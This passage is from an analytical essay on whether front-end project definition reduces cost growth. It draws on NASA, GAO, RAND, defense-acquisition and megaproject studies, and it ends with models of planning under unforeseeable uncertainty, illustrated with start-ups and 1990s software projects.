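| Both | 4 | 80% |
| No growth | 5 | – |

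Instrument problems were the most common cause of delay, affecting 18 of the 40 launches, while late rockets delayed 10. Better front-end definition might have revealed some of the instrument problems earlier, but it could hardly have prevented delays to rockets supplied by others. The classification of causes is approximate because it relied on short explanations in NASA's public budget documents.

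Bitten and colleagues also blame optimism in the first estimates. In NASA's Discovery program, teams compete to fly a planetary mission under a fixed cost cap. The early winners mostly stayed close to budget, but in later rounds costs grew by more than 20 percent on average. The researchers suspect that growing competition led proposers to overestimate how easily they could reuse old designs or finish new technology. NASA managers also had a reason to accept low estimates, which helped programs get started.

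Eight of the missions had to launch in a fixed window, such as the one for Mars that opens every 26 months. Their costs grew by 4.5 percent on average, compared with 33 percent for the others. This seems to conflict with IPA's finding that deadline-driven projects go badly over budget. The eight missions' costs probably grew less because a fixed launch date limits how long a team can keep spending. Several of them were also early Discovery missions with strict budgets. But NASA lost two of the eight, compared with one of the other 32. Three failures are too few to establish a difference, though earlier research had also linked schedule pressure to failure. If a team saved money by launching with unresolved problems, low cost growth is a poor sign of success.

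### Why later studies found no correlation with spending

Congress asked for an outside review of cost growth in NASA's science missions, and the National Research Council's *Controlling Cost Growth of NASA Earth and Space Science Missions* (2010) examined ten earlier studies and related analyses. The typical cost growth reported in this earlier work ranged from 23 to 77 percent. Much of that range comes from different samples and different starting dates. For the Chandra X-ray telescope, one study reported growth of 5 percent, another −2 percent, and a 1992 GAO study 194 percent. GAO measured growth from the start of the project and finished its study before NASA reduced the telescope's scope.

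An appendix to the review, the National Academies' *Findings and Recommendations from Primary References*, lists what each study found and advised. Six recommended more time and money for Phases A and B:

- Bitten and colleagues' study of 40 missions
- Langley Research Center's study of 15 missions (2007)
- a presentation of the same Langley data by Perry and Bruno (2008)
- a presentation by Tom Coonce of NASA's Cost Analysis Division (2007)
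- a paper by Freaner and colleagues on optimism in early designs (2008)
- GAO's 1992 report

Yet the two Langley sources, which were among the six that recommended more early definition, found no discernible correlation between the share of funds spent in Phase B and cost growth. A later comparison by Mlynczak and Perry (2009) also found none.

The studies mostly covered the same missions, so their three failures to find a link are not independent. A correlation as strong as the one in Gruhl's chart would probably show up in a sample of 15, but one of 0.4 could easily go unnoticed. The lack of a visible pattern is therefore some evidence that the link was weaker in later missions than in Gruhl's chart, but not that there was no link.

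Measured cost growth also depends on the starting date. The three studies measured growth from the beginning of Phase B, while NASA approves a mission at the end of that phase.

| | Thorough Phase B | Hasty Phase B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate at the start of Phase B | 100 | 100 |
| Estimate at approval | 120 | 100 |
| Final cost | 125 | 125 |
| Cost growth from the start of Phase B | 25% | 25% |
| Cost growth from approval | 4% | 25% |

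The thorough team discovered most of the extra cost before approval, which is the purpose of definition. A study that measures from the start of Phase B still counts that cost as growth. The National Research Council makes this point, which would also explain why Hearth, who judged programs against their plans at the end of Phase B, got a more favorable result.

If definition made missions cheaper as well as making their estimates more accurate, the final cost in the first column would be lower, and the saving would appear whichever starting date was used. The missing correlation is therefore consistent with RAND's finding about the accuracy of estimates, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that definition reduces project costs. Early spending may also have produced less definition than it appeared to, because many teams were still competing for selection during Phase B and had reason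 to play down the problems they found.

Langley's researchers also found no correlation between cost growth and the share of funds spent before the critical design review, which comes about halfway through development. They found a possible correlation between completing substantial activity before that review and lower cost growth. Finished work may therefore matter more than money spent, though the second result was tentative.

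Planned reserves, money set aside for problems, did not correlate with cost growth in the same three studies. Several members of the review committee had seen teams create a reserve by cutting the basic budget below what the work would cost. Such a mission has the recommended 20 or 30 percent reserve on paper but no more money than before.

Most cost growth also appeared late. In the Langley data, excluding growth from external causes, costs had risen 7 percent by the critical design review and 28 percent by launch. Engineers are supposed to have settled the design by that review, but the committee suspected that some teams held it because the schedule required it, before their designs were ready. Costs could therefore have been recognized late because of poor definition as well as problems that only testing could uncover.

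### The joint confidence level

NASA now tries to correct for optimism by estimating the probability that a project will meet both its budget and its deadline, called the joint cost and schedule confidence level (JCL). Analysts link the tasks in a schedule, attach costs to them, and give each cost and duration a range. They also add risks, such as a failed vibration test, each with a probability and a consequence. A computer then simulates the project thousands of times.

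Suppose that out of 10,000 simulated projects, 8,000 finish within budget, 7,800 finish on time, and 7,000 do both. The JCL is then 70 percent, even though the chance of finishing within budget is 80 percent. NASA has generally aimed for a JCL of 70 percent in its commitments on large projects since 2009.

The result of a joint confidence level (JCL) calculation depends on which risks the analysts include. Butts and Linton (2009) argue in *The Joint Confidence Level Paradox* that NASA claims to seek the probable cost but leaves known risks out of its analyses. Their long list of risks includes hurricanes, strikes, late funding, contract disputes and changes in scope. If a calculation gives a JCL of 70 percent but omits independent risks that have a 30 percent chance of making the plan fail, the real probability of success is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent.

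Butts and Linton offer two explanations. Either the risks are too complex to quantify, or the agency cares more about keeping programs fundable than about accuracy. To support the second, they quote an unnamed European official who says that planners realize the budget is too low but find it hard to tell managers and private actors, who know that "high costs reduce the chances of funding." Hodge had described a similar incentive. Program managers usually presented only the costs they controlled, which could leave out the launch, new buildings and civil servants' pay. He believed this helped explain why program costs roughly tripled between approval and completion. He also noted the worry that some programs would never win approval if managers presented every cost.

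On this account, more front-end work alone would not fix NASA's estimates. It gives planners better information about the likely cost, but the people who need the funding may still have good reason to prefer a lower estimate.

According to GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2026), NASA makes one agreement with the project manager and a second, larger commitment that includes reserves headquarters may hold. GAO measures overruns against the larger commitment, so a project can exceed its manager's budget without adding to GAO's overrun totals.

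Four projects finished development during GAO's latest review. One, a probe that studies the edge of the solar system, launched early and under budget. The other three missed their original cost and schedule commitments by wide margins, with costs growing 47 to 64 percent. If every commitment had a true 70 percent chance of success, three or more misses out of four would happen about 8 percent of the time. This suggests that NASA's confidence levels may be too high, but four projects are too few to settle the question.

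### Orion and the average

GAO's July 2026 assessment covers 18 major projects in development, which together have exceeded their original development budgets by $4.7 billion. The Orion crew capsule, which carried astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, accounts for $3.5 billion of that, or 73 percent. The averages below are calculated from GAO's figures for each project, which include inflation.

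| Development cost growth | All 18 projects | Without Orion |
|---|---|---|
| Total overruns divided by total budgets | 16.5% | 5.7% |
| Simple average of the projects | 12.3% | 10.0% |
| Median project | 0% | 0% |

Orion dominates the first row because its original budget was almost a quarter of the whole portfolio. The median project has reported no growth, partly because many of the projects are young and GAO expects new ones to report little or no growth in their first year. NASA was also reviewing the estimates of several large lunar projects, so some projects that have reported no growth may report it later.

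The next assessment will exclude Orion and the other three finished projects, along with a rocket upgrade that NASA has discontinued. If nothing else changed, these removals would lower the portfolio's total cost growth from 16.5 percent to about 3 percent without any improvement in project management.

The James Webb Space Telescope caused the same difficulty in earlier years. According to a SatNews (2016) reprint of GAO's findings, GAO began reporting results with and without Webb because its cost growth had hidden the performance of the other projects. GAO's *NASA Acquisition Management* reports that average growth fell from more than 14 percent in 2011 to 3 percent in 2014, but it mentions excluding Webb only for the 2014 figure. GAO reported in 2020 that the portfolio's cost growth had reached almost 28 percent by May 2019. From these averages alone, a reader could easily credit or blame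 NASA's planning for changes that came from one telescope or from the mix of projects.

Better definition could also save only a limited amount unless it works on the few missions where most cost growth occurs. Of the 40 missions that Bitten and colleagues studied, 11 produced about 80 percent of the total growth in dollars, while the 26 with the least growth produced only 8 percent. If better definition had eliminated the net growth on all 26, the typical mission would have had much less cost growth, but NASA would have saved very little.

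### Technology maturity before approval

GAO's standard for NASA projects is that critical technologies should reach TRL 6, meaning a prototype works in a relevant environment, by the preliminary design review, which comes shortly before approval. In 2014 GAO reported that projects were continuing to get better at maturing their technologies by then.

Excluding Webb, cost growth was low that year, but it is hard to tell whether mature technology was the reason, because new projects were entering the portfolio and would have reported little growth in any case. The later rise to 28 percent doesn't disprove a link either, because cost growth in a few large projects can outweigh an improvement in all the others. A proper test would compare projects of similar age and difficulty that did and didn't meet the standard.

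Evidence from individual missions points more clearly to technology. Instruments were the largest source of growth within projects' control, and the National Research Council found that technologies were sometimes less ready at the start than NASA had assumed. An immature instrument can also disrupt the design of the rest of the spacecraft, which depends partly on the instrument's weight, power needs and pointing accuracy.

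The lunar lander that SpaceX is developing for NASA is a current example. It has to refuel in space, and by 2026 its propellant-transfer demonstration was more than a year late. GAO had warned in 2021 and 2023 that the planned pace was much faster than that of other spaceflight programs. In July 2026 the project was still within its baseline cost and schedule, but GAO reported that technical and other risks would probably delay it.

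The National Research Council advised NASA to strengthen its general work on technology, especially for instruments, and to improve its estimates and reviews. Its advice on technology is similar to GAO's advice on weapons, which is to develop difficult technology before a project depends on it.

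## Does better definition cause better outcomes?

Suppose a plant will cost $1,000 million whatever its owner does before approval. If the owner prepares carefully and estimates $950 million, the plant will show 5 percent cost growth. If the owner skips that work and estimates $600 million, the same plant will show 67 percent. Data on many such owners would show a strong correlation between better definition and lower cost growth, even though definition hadn't reduced the construction cost of any plant.

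Definition might also make the plant itself cheaper. An owner who settles the layout before ordering steel won't have to move columns later or pay crews to wait for new drawings. So the claim that definition improves outcomes can mean that it makes estimates more accurate or that it makes projects cheaper. Most of the evidence from industry, defense and NASA is about the accuracy of estimates.

### What each measure can detect

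The table shows three owners building the same kind of plant, which costs $1,000 million on average across the industry.

| | Estimate at approval | Actual cost | Cost growth | Cost competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner A does little definition | $600 million | $1,000 million | 67% | 1.00 |
| Owner B's definition improves only the estimate | $950 million | $1,000 million | 5% | 1.00 |
| Owner C's definition also prevents late changes | $850 million | $900 million | 6% | 0.90 |

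Owner C saved $100 million, but cost growth doesn't distinguish C from B. RAND's estimate ratio doesn't either, because it compares the same two figures as cost growth does. Only cost competitiveness shows the saving.

Schedule slip also depends on what was promised. IPA's low-carbon projects slipped more than others largely because their teams had promised to finish sooner. Even measured performance depends partly on what was promised. If the solvent company discovers before approval that its reactor will clog, it can lower the plant's design capacity, and output as a share of that capacity will rise even though the plant makes no more solvent.

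A more accurate estimate is still valuable. If the plant is worth only $900 million to its owner, Owner B will see an estimate of $950 million and decide not to build, while Owner A will build it and lose $100 million. Data on finished projects don't show this benefit, because B's plant was never built.

The evidence that better definition makes projects cheaper is much weaker. RAND and GAO measured costs against estimates, so their results could reflect more accurate estimates rather than savings. The NASA studies that measured cost growth from the start of Phase B could have detected real savings, but they found no correlation between early spending and cost growth. The main direct evidence is IPA's finding that well-defined projects at existing sites were about 15 percent more cost-effective, but those sites differed from others in more than their front-end work.

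### Other explanations for the link

Some projects are easier both to define and to build on budget, which can make definition look more useful than it is. Engineers can quickly finish the drawings for the tenth copy of a refinery unit, and they would probably build it close to budget even with mediocre drawings. RAND's cost equation partly adjusts for difficulty by including new technology, impurities and complexity, and definition still mattered. GAO's averages don't adjust for difficulty. Difficulty can also hide a benefit of definition, since a cautious sponsor may do the most front-end work on the riskiest projects.

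Capable owners probably both define and build projects well. Marton's best-defined sites also kept their specialists longer and gave project managers fewer jobs at once. A better test would compare well-defined and rushed projects within one company, because the company's general skill couldn't explain a difference between them. IPA probably has data on enough projects to do this, but its published averages combine projects from different companies.

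Canceled projects are mostly missing from the data. In *Evidence on the Effect of DoD Acquisition Policy and Process* (2014), McNicol and Wu of the Institute for Defense Analyses had cost growth figures for 151 of 309 major weapon programs, and for none of the roughly 75 that the Defense Department canceled with little or no production. If poorly defined programs are more likely to be canceled, leaving out canceled programs makes definition look less useful than it is. But thorough definition may also expose bad projects in time to cancel them. The remaining well-defined projects would then look good partly because their owners had dropped the worst ones.

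Approving projects based on their cost estimates can create overruns, even when every estimator is honest. Suppose a company considers three plants that will each cost $1,000 million. It estimates the costs at $700 million, $1,000 million and $1,300 million, which is right on average. The company approves any plant with an estimate of $1,000 million or less. The two approved plants have cost growth of 43 percent and zero, an average of 21 percent. Now suppose more front-end work narrows the estimates to $900 million, $1,000 million and $1,100 million. The company approves the same two plants, but their average cost growth is only 6 percent. The extra front-end work reduced cost growth without changing what the plants cost.

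Hindsight may have biased RAND's ratings and GAO's technology readiness levels, but not the scores that IPA gives before approval. However, IPA's clients see those scores, and an owner with a Poor rating may add contingency money or postpone approval. That would weaken the correlation between the score and cost growth. Hindsight can also mislead people who investigate a single failure, because almost every plan has gaps, and people notice a missing soil survey only if the foundations sink.

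### Optimism and deliberate understatement

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, puts much of the blame for overruns on the people who present the estimates. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the construction costs of 258 transport projects, worth $90 billion in total, with the estimates at the decision to build, after removing inflation. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86 percent of projects.

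| Type of project | Average cost growth |
|---|---|
| Rail | 44.7% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% |
| Roads | 20.4% |
| All 258 projects | 28% |

The standard deviation for the whole sample was 39 percentage points, so individual results varied enormously.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that if the errors were honest mistakes, estimates would be too high about as often as too low, and estimators would improve with experience. Neither was true in their data. They conclude that the best explanation is "strategic misrepresentation, i.e., lying", but acknowledge that their data don't prove it, since proof would require asking many forecasters and promoters about their intentions.

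Flyvbjerg (2009), in *Survival of the Un-fittest*, considers optimism as an alternative explanation for the errors. People tend to underestimate the time and cost of their own plans, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. This fits the direction of the errors, but Flyvbjerg doubts that a whole profession would keep making the same innocent mistake for decades. Competition for money would explain why the errors persist, because promoters who understate costs and overstate benefits win approval. As a result, the projects that look best on paper tend to disappoint most. Rail projects fit this pattern on benefits as well as costs, carrying on average 51.4 percent fewer passengers than forecast.

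Lopsided errors are weaker evidence of optimism or lying than they seem. In the three-plant example, honest estimates that were right on average still produced overruns, because the company approved only the plants that looked cheap. More experience wouldn't remove that bias unless it made the estimates more precise. The transport data leave out rejected projects, so we can't tell how much of the 28 percent came from selection and how much from optimism or lying.

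The lower figure for roads fits the idea that incentives matter. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that states receive most US highway money through a formula, so a road agency usually gains little from a low estimate. But roads are also technically simpler than tunnels, which could explain the lower figure too.

If Flyvbjerg is right about promoters' motives, those motives could explain part of the link between definition and cost growth. A promoter who wants a low estimate has a reason not to drill for soil samples. The desire for approval then causes both a poor definition score and a large overrun. Making the promoter drill would help only if the estimate used the results. Flyvbjerg (2014), in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, also warns that sponsors often commit to one concept early and barely examine the alternatives, so a team can thoroughly define a project that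 was the wrong choice.

### The dispute over baselines and scope

Construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui reject Flyvbjerg's account. They object to measuring overruns from the decision to build, because the design is still immature then, and argue that much of the apparent overrun is the cost of later changes in scope.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues had answered both objections in 2002. They say the right baseline is the estimate at the decision to build, because decision makers rely on it. On scope, they discuss the Blue Line, a light rail line in Los Angeles. Its builders added safer street crossings, better sidewalks and new fences, so one could say that the finished line was a different project from the one estimated. They reply that promoters routinely leave such items out to get approval, knowing that someone will have to add them later.

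Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui's objection matters most when we judge forecasters. If a city asks for better sidewalks after approval, the forecaster hasn't made a mistake. But approval is the right baseline for testing front-end definition, because definition means settling the scope by then.

For almost 20 years, the Defense Department recorded why program costs rose, separating scope changes (decisions to buy more or less capability) from what it called "mistakes", such as unrealistic estimates and bad management. *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (McNicol, 2018) reports the results. Among programs approved in two long periods of tight budgets, unit costs grew by 34 percent, and scope changes accounted for 12 percentage points of that growth. Among programs approved from 1981 to 1986, when money was plentiful, unit costs grew by 14 percent,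 and scope changes accounted for 11 points. Scope changes thus contributed substantially to cost growth, but mistakes accounted for almost two-thirds of it in the tight years. The split is approximate because a program's original requirements are often ambiguous.

### Forecasting from similar projects

Flyvbjerg's remedy is what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the outside view. Planners normally build an estimate from the details of their own project. With the outside view, they find similar finished projects, look at how far they missed their estimates, and adjust their own estimate accordingly. If a city estimates a new rail line at $2 billion, the average rail overrun of 44.7 percent implies a cost of about $2.9 billion. Planners then use the spread of past overruns to decide how much more to hold in reserve.

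Flyvbjerg (2012), in *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management*, cites an experiment in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84 percent of their peers. When researchers first asked another group about their own and their peers' entrance scores, that group's average estimate was 20 percent lower, though still too high.

The method works best for people who want an accurate forecast. Promoters who understate costs on purpose have no use for it, so Flyvbjerg recommends that governments refuse to fund projects that don't use it. The British and Danish transport ministries require it. The method is harder to apply to unfamiliar technology because few similar projects have been finished.

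The outside view can reduce cost growth without more front-end work. If Owner A had raised its $600 million estimate by 60 percent, to $960 million, cost growth would have fallen from 67 to 4 percent. The owner would have known no more about the site or the design, and the plant would have cost the same. Low cost growth is therefore poor evidence that a project was well defined.

### Defense programs before and after 1969

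In an ideal test, researchers would choose projects at random and have their owners do more front-end work. Owners of billion-dollar projects are unlikely to agree to that, so the next best evidence comes from changes in the rules on front-end work.

In July 1969 David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, introduced a policy known as "fly before you buy". It added a phase in which programs had to mature their critical technologies before full development. McNicol tested whether this and later reforms reduced cost growth, using 156 completed weapon programs approved between 1965 and 2009. McNicol measured growth in cost per unit since Milestone B, adjusted for inflation and for changes in the number of units bought, and separated programs approved under tight budgets from those approved when money was easier to get. The table shows average growth, with the number of programs in parentheses.

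| Rules in force at approval | Tight budgets | Looser budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–1969, before Packard's reforms | 74% (16) | – |
| 1970–1982 | 37% (49) | 13% (6) |
| 1983–1989 | 34% (11) | 20% (29) |
| 1990–1993 and 2001–2009 | 40% (15) | 2% (11) |
| 1994–2000 | 31% (19) | – |

Cost growth halved after Packard's reforms, and in years when budgets were tight it stayed near the new level for the next three decades. Most of the improvement came from fewer extreme overruns. Unit costs grew by at least 134 percent in 3 of 16 programs before the reforms, but in only 2 of the 94 programs approved in tight years afterwards. Avoiding large overruns matters a lot because, in McNicol and Wu's earlier sample, programs whose unit costs grew by 50 percent or more accounted for over three-quarters of all growth.

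But Packard changed several things at once. The reforms also banned total package procurement, in which a contractor agreed to a fixed price for both developing and producing a weapon before development began. When McNicol leaves out programs with such contracts, average cost growth is 65 percent before the reforms and 35 percent after. With so few programs, a gap that large could easily be chance (p = 0.16). The department dropped the ban in 1977, and three programs approved in the mid-1980s used similar contracts. Their unit costs grew by 57, 70 and 123 percent.

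Even without those contracts, extreme overruns became significantly rarer, and McNicol thinks the new technology phase is probably part of the reason. But Packard also introduced independent cost estimates and a more formal review, which could have made estimates more realistic without maturing any technology. No group of programs kept the old rules after 1969 for comparison.

Later reforms brought no further significant reduction, but this isn't strong evidence against early work. McNicol finds that Packard's rules remained largely intact, so the later changes were fairly small. GAO also reported in 2006 that the department frequently bypassed key steps of its knowledge-based policy. But the department's *Performance of Defense Acquisition System 2015* (2015) reports that cost growth was generally at or better than historical levels and that contractors were meeting cost targets more often.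 It suggests that the Better Buying Power reforms may deserve some credit, but those reforms had many parts, so the results don't isolate the effect of front-end work.

### The effect of tight budgets

Budgets made a large difference even when the rules stayed the same. Across all periods, unit costs grew by 42 percent for programs approved in tight years and by 15 percent for the rest. McNicol's main explanation is that stronger competition for money gives the military services more reason to submit unrealistically low estimates. This agrees with Flyvbjerg's account. Tight budgets may also have led programs to do less early work, but McNicol had no measure of definition with which to test this.

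But low estimates can't be the whole explanation. After 1969, costs grew by an average of only 15 percent in programs approved and completed while budgets were tight, and by 45 percent in those approved in tight years that continued into looser ones. Longer programs have more time to overrun, but in a regression that allowed for this, costs grew by about 4 percentage points for each year of loose budgets and by less than 1 point for each tight year. McNicol suggests that programs short of money hold down cost growth by delivering less capable weapons than they promised, and that when budgets loosen, they use the extra money to catch up or add capabilities.

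McNicol also estimates how much of the growth was real extra cost. For 45 programs approved between 1987 and 2002, unit costs grew by 37 percent on average. About 12 percentage points came from changes in capability, 21 from unrealistic estimates at approval, and at most 4 from bad management and outside events. McNicol compares a program with an unrealistic estimate to a contract for a Cadillac with only enough funding for a Chevrolet. The Cadillac would have cost about the same with a realistic budget, so most of the 21 points was probably money that the department would have had to spend anyway.

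Underfunding still wastes some money, because the department has to delay, shrink or cancel programs to cover the gap. The only published estimate that McNicol found puts this waste at 2 to 8 percent of the original cost, though later work suggests the upper end could be higher. Honest estimates would therefore reduce cost growth much more than they would reduce actual cost.

### Programs with and without a demonstration phase

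Some weapon programs go through a demonstration phase before full development. *NAVAIR Cost Growth Study* (Summerville, Dameron and colleagues, 2001) compared the development costs of 25 programs that had this phase with those of 140 that did not, using averages that give more weight to larger programs.

| Growth in development cost | With demonstration phase | Without |
|---|---|---|
| During the demonstration phase | 20% | – |
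| After full development started | 8% | 25% |
| Total since the first estimate | 30% | 25% |

After the start of full development, cost growth was two-thirds lower in programs with a demonstration phase. The gap is smaller when every program counts equally, at 31 percent with the phase against 43 percent without it. The advantage disappears when growth is counted from the first estimate. Total growth for programs with the phase falls to 21 percent if the count includes a drop in estimated cost between the two phases, which Summerville and colleagues attribute to the way analysts corrected for quantities. Either way, demonstration seems mainly to have revealed cost growth earlier.

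Learning about a cost early is useful, but it doesn't by itself reduce the cost. The totals may also understate the benefit of the demonstration phase. Programs with the phase made their first estimates at an earlier stage, when estimates are usually worse, and may have included it because their technology was riskier. The phase could therefore have saved money even if total cost growth was similar with and without it. Testing this would require comparing the actual costs of similar weapons developed with and without the phase.

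### How well supported each causal claim is

From best to least supported, the main causal claims are:

1. Better definition makes estimates more accurate. This is very likely true. RAND found it after allowing for new technology and complexity, and the mechanism is simple, since an estimator can't price equipment that nobody has specified yet.
2. Maturing technology before approval reduces cost growth afterwards. This is probably true, and GAO's comparisons and the demonstration-phase data both support it. An unknown part of the reduction is growth that moved to an earlier phase.
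3. Rules that require more early work prevent some extreme overruns. The 1969 reforms are reasonable evidence for this, but they rest on 16 earlier programs and coincided with a change in contracts.
4. Better definition makes projects cheaper. This is plausible, because late changes clearly cost money. The true saving is probably smaller than IPA's 15 percent, since well-defined projects also tend to have better staff and better-run teams.
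5. Better scope definition makes the finished plant or weapon work better. The evidence for this is weakest. RAND could predict most of the variation in plants' output without using its definition score.

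## Does early definition help when the unknowns cannot be planned for?

Early definition helps when it finds enough of a project's problems before they become expensive. If nobody could have listed the worst problems at the start, more planning will find few of them, and a team may do better to experiment and revise. Studies of start-ups, software and research funding mostly support this view, but they are fewer and smaller than the studies of industrial projects, and one well-known body of research on new products suggests the opposite.

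### The break-even point

Suppose a project has 20 unknowns, each of which will cause a problem. Studying one in advance costs $1 million, and correcting a problem late costs $5 million. The owner pays for 20 studies, and any problem they reveal costs nothing more to fix.

| Share of the unknowns revealed | Late corrections avoided | Saving | Cost of study | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | $90 million | $20 million | $70 million |
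| 50% | 10 | $50 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| 20% | 4 | $20 million | $20 million | 0 |
| 10% | 2 | $10 million | $20 million | −$10 million |

Planning breaks even when

share revealed = cost of studying one unknown / cost of correcting one late

which is 1/5, or 20 percent, in this example. If a late correction cost $10 million, planning would pay at any share above 10 percent. If it cost only $2 million, the share would have to exceed 50 percent. So planning is usually a better bargain for things made of steel and concrete than for things that are cheap to change.

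Nobody can commission a study of a problem they haven't thought of. The owner pays to study 20 things that might go wrong, and the share depends on how many of the real problems are among them. Under unforeseeable uncertainty the share is low, because planners can't list the unknowns that matter. This is different from having a wide range of possible outcomes. A builder who doesn't know whether the soil is wet can drill a hole, or write one plan for wet soil and another for dry. The solvent company can't test or plan for a tar that forms only in large reactors and that no chemist has seen.

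A company that has finished many similar projects can estimate the share by checking how many of those projects' expensive late problems appeared on the original risk lists. A project unlike any before it has no such record, so its managers must guess whether the share is above or below the break-even point.

The example also leaves out a cost of planning on wrong assumptions. A team that has signed contracts and ordered equipment for a detailed design may pay more for a late correction than a team that had not committed to one design.

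### Follow a plan, learn, or select

Pich, Loch and De Meyer (2002), in *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management*, set out a formal model of when a plan is enough. They write the value of a project as

payoff = Π(M(ω, A), A)

Here ω is the state of the world at the start, including every factor that could affect the project, and A is the set of actions the team takes. M describes how those actions change the world, and Π gives the value of the result. If the team knew ω and M exactly, and the problem weren't too large to solve, it could choose the actions whose result has the highest value.

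Real teams know less than that. They sort possible states of the world into groups, called events, and use a simplified version of M. Planning can still work if two conditions hold:

- any two states in the same event lead to the same payoff, whatever the team does
- the team's simplified model never rules out a result that could actually happen

The solvent company's plan might distinguish wood that arrives on time from wood that arrives late, but treat wet and dry wood as the same. If wet wood produces tar faster, the first condition fails. The company will have no contingency plan for wet wood, and better forecasts of delivery dates won't help.

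When both conditions hold, the team can write a policy in advance for how it will respond to each possible signal. Pich and colleagues call this instructionism, and it covers most of standard project management, including schedules, spare time, risk lists and contingency plans. The conditions can fail because the team is unaware of an important factor, or because so many factors interact that nobody can work out their combined effect. In the model, the team then has two other strategies, learning and selectionism.

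| Strategy | What the team does | When it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Instructionism | Fixes its actions in advance, including responses to foreseen events | The team can list what matters and predict the effects of its actions |
| Learning | Plans only the next tasks in detail, watches for surprises, and revises the plan or even the goal | Important factors are unknown, but results along the way are informative and the deadline is not too tight |
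| Selectionism | Tries several solutions and keeps the one that works best | The options are too complex to compare beforehand, or learning is slow or expensive, and the result is urgent |

One of their examples, a housing development in California called Ladera Ranch, needed two of these strategies. The earthmoving team knew that soil moisture would vary. It could in theory have planned for every combination of soils, but there were far too many, so it met weekly and replanned as it dug. This was still instructionism, because everyone knew which facts mattered. When the diggers found prehistoric ruins or a rare species, no existing plan applied and the team had to work out a new response. It could do so partly because it had built enough trust with subcontractors for them to start work before anyone drew up a new contract.

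To illustrate the choice between learning and selectionism, suppose each attempt at a problem takes a year and has a 20 percent chance of working, and the team has the resources for five attempts.

| Approach | Chance that at least one attempt works | Average number of attempts paid for | Longest possible wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent attempts at once | 67% | 5 | 1 year |
| One after another, learning nothing | 67% | 3.4 | 5 years |
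| One after another, with each failure adding 10 percentage points to the next attempt's chance | 93% | 2.9 | 5 years |

Learning is cheaper and more likely to succeed here, but it could take five times as long. The 67 percent chance for parallel attempts holds only if they fail for different reasons. If all five depend on the same false assumption, they will all fail, and the team will have paid for five attempts to discover one error. Pich and colleagues note that teams can also combine the two strategies by sharing results between parallel attempts and stopping those that fall behind.

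Under their model, early work can still be useful, even for very uncertain projects. They advise teams to start by judging how much they already know, and whether the gaps come from missing factors or from too many interacting ones. They also point out that a project's initial definition partly determines how uncertain it is, since choosing a new technology over a proven one adds unknowns.

The model explains why different methods could suit different projects, but it doesn't show how often each one works. The 2002 paper supports it with examples and an analogy to biology, where species survive through inherited responses, through learning, or by producing many varied offspring. Pich and colleagues acknowledged that precise rules for choosing a strategy were still unknown and that the theory needed empirical testing.

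### Fifty-eight start-ups

*Managing Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty in Startup Companies* (Sommer, Loch and Dong, 2009) tested the idea on 58 new companies. It examined which approach was associated with the best results at different levels of complexity and unforeseeable uncertainty. The paper defines unforeseeable uncertainty as the inability to recognize and describe all the variables that affect performance.

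Ordinary risk planning was enough when both complexity and unforeseeable uncertainty were low. Trial-and-error learning had the most potential when unforeseeable uncertainty was high. When both were high, running several approaches in parallel did best, but only if the company could wait to choose until it saw how they performed in the market.

Parallel trials help only when the test resembles the real project closely enough to rank the options correctly, and that could be hard to achieve. If the solvent company ran three small pilot reactors for a month and kept the best, it might well choose the wrong one, because tar takes longer than a month to build up and may behave differently in a larger vessel.

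These results match the 2002 model closely, and they compare planning with its alternatives within one group of companies. But 58 start-ups spread evenly over the four combinations of high and low would give fewer than 15 in each, so a few companies could change the results substantially. The founders also chose their own approaches, and a capable founder may be both quicker to notice that a plan has failed and more likely to succeed for other reasons. Loch was one of the three developers of the original theory, so this is not a fully independent test.

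### Internet software in the 1990s

*Developing Products on "Internet Time"* (MacCormack, Verganti and Iansiti, 2001) studied 29 completed projects from 17 software firms, including versions of the Netscape and Microsoft web browsers. The market was only a few years old, and customers' needs could change before a product was finished. Firms at the time usually froze the design, built each part, and tested the whole system near the end.

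The researchers measured how much of the final product existed when customers first saw it, not the date on which each team froze its design. The average project had 41 percent of its features built when customers saw the first prototype, and 77 percent when they received the first beta, an incomplete version they could use. One team released its beta at 34 percent, which left it far more room to respond to feedback.

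Fourteen reviewers from trade journals and websites then scored each product from 1 to 7 against its competitors at launch, with 4 meaning equal quality. The average score was 4.46, with a standard deviation of 0.49. The table shows the share of variation in quality that each factor explained, measured by adjusted R-squared, which corrects for the number of predictors.

| Factor | Variation in quality explained |
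|---|---|
| Showing customers an early version sooner | 36% |
| Spending relatively more on the product's architecture | 15% |
| Making the parts work together sooner | 15% |
| Having a team with experience of several earlier projects | None |
| Early customer feedback, architecture, experience and total resources combined | 54% |

Products that reached customers one standard deviation earlier scored 0.31 points higher, a fairly large difference given that most products in the sample scored between 4 and 5. Early feedback didn't seem to require more staff time. If anything, projects that showed their work later used more resources for their size, though the link was weak.

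The result for architecture is evidence for one kind of early work. Architecture is the division of a program into parts and the rules for how they connect. A manager at the search company AltaVista explained that its designers put the independence of the parts ahead of speed, so that changing one part would not disturb the others. Such work doesn't reveal any more unknowns, but in the break-even example it is like spending money at the start to reduce the cost of a late correction from $5 million to $2 million.

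One firm submitted two projects, one it considered successful and one it considered poorly executed. Reviewers scored the second higher. The first had followed its original specification closely, and its product was out of date at launch. The second had kept changing as competitors released new features, and it produced the better product with relatively fewer resources. A measure that counts late changes as failures would have wrongly ranked the first project higher.

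Still, 29 projects are few for an equation with four predictors. The firms reported on their own development processes, and 22 of the 39 firms the team approached did not take part. Better programmers may also have something worth showing customers sooner. Because every project came from the same turbulent industry, the study can't show that early feedback matters more there than elsewhere. MacCormack and colleagues say that the same practices might also help in stable industries, and that only a study of several industries could settle the question.

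### Products with a sharp early definition

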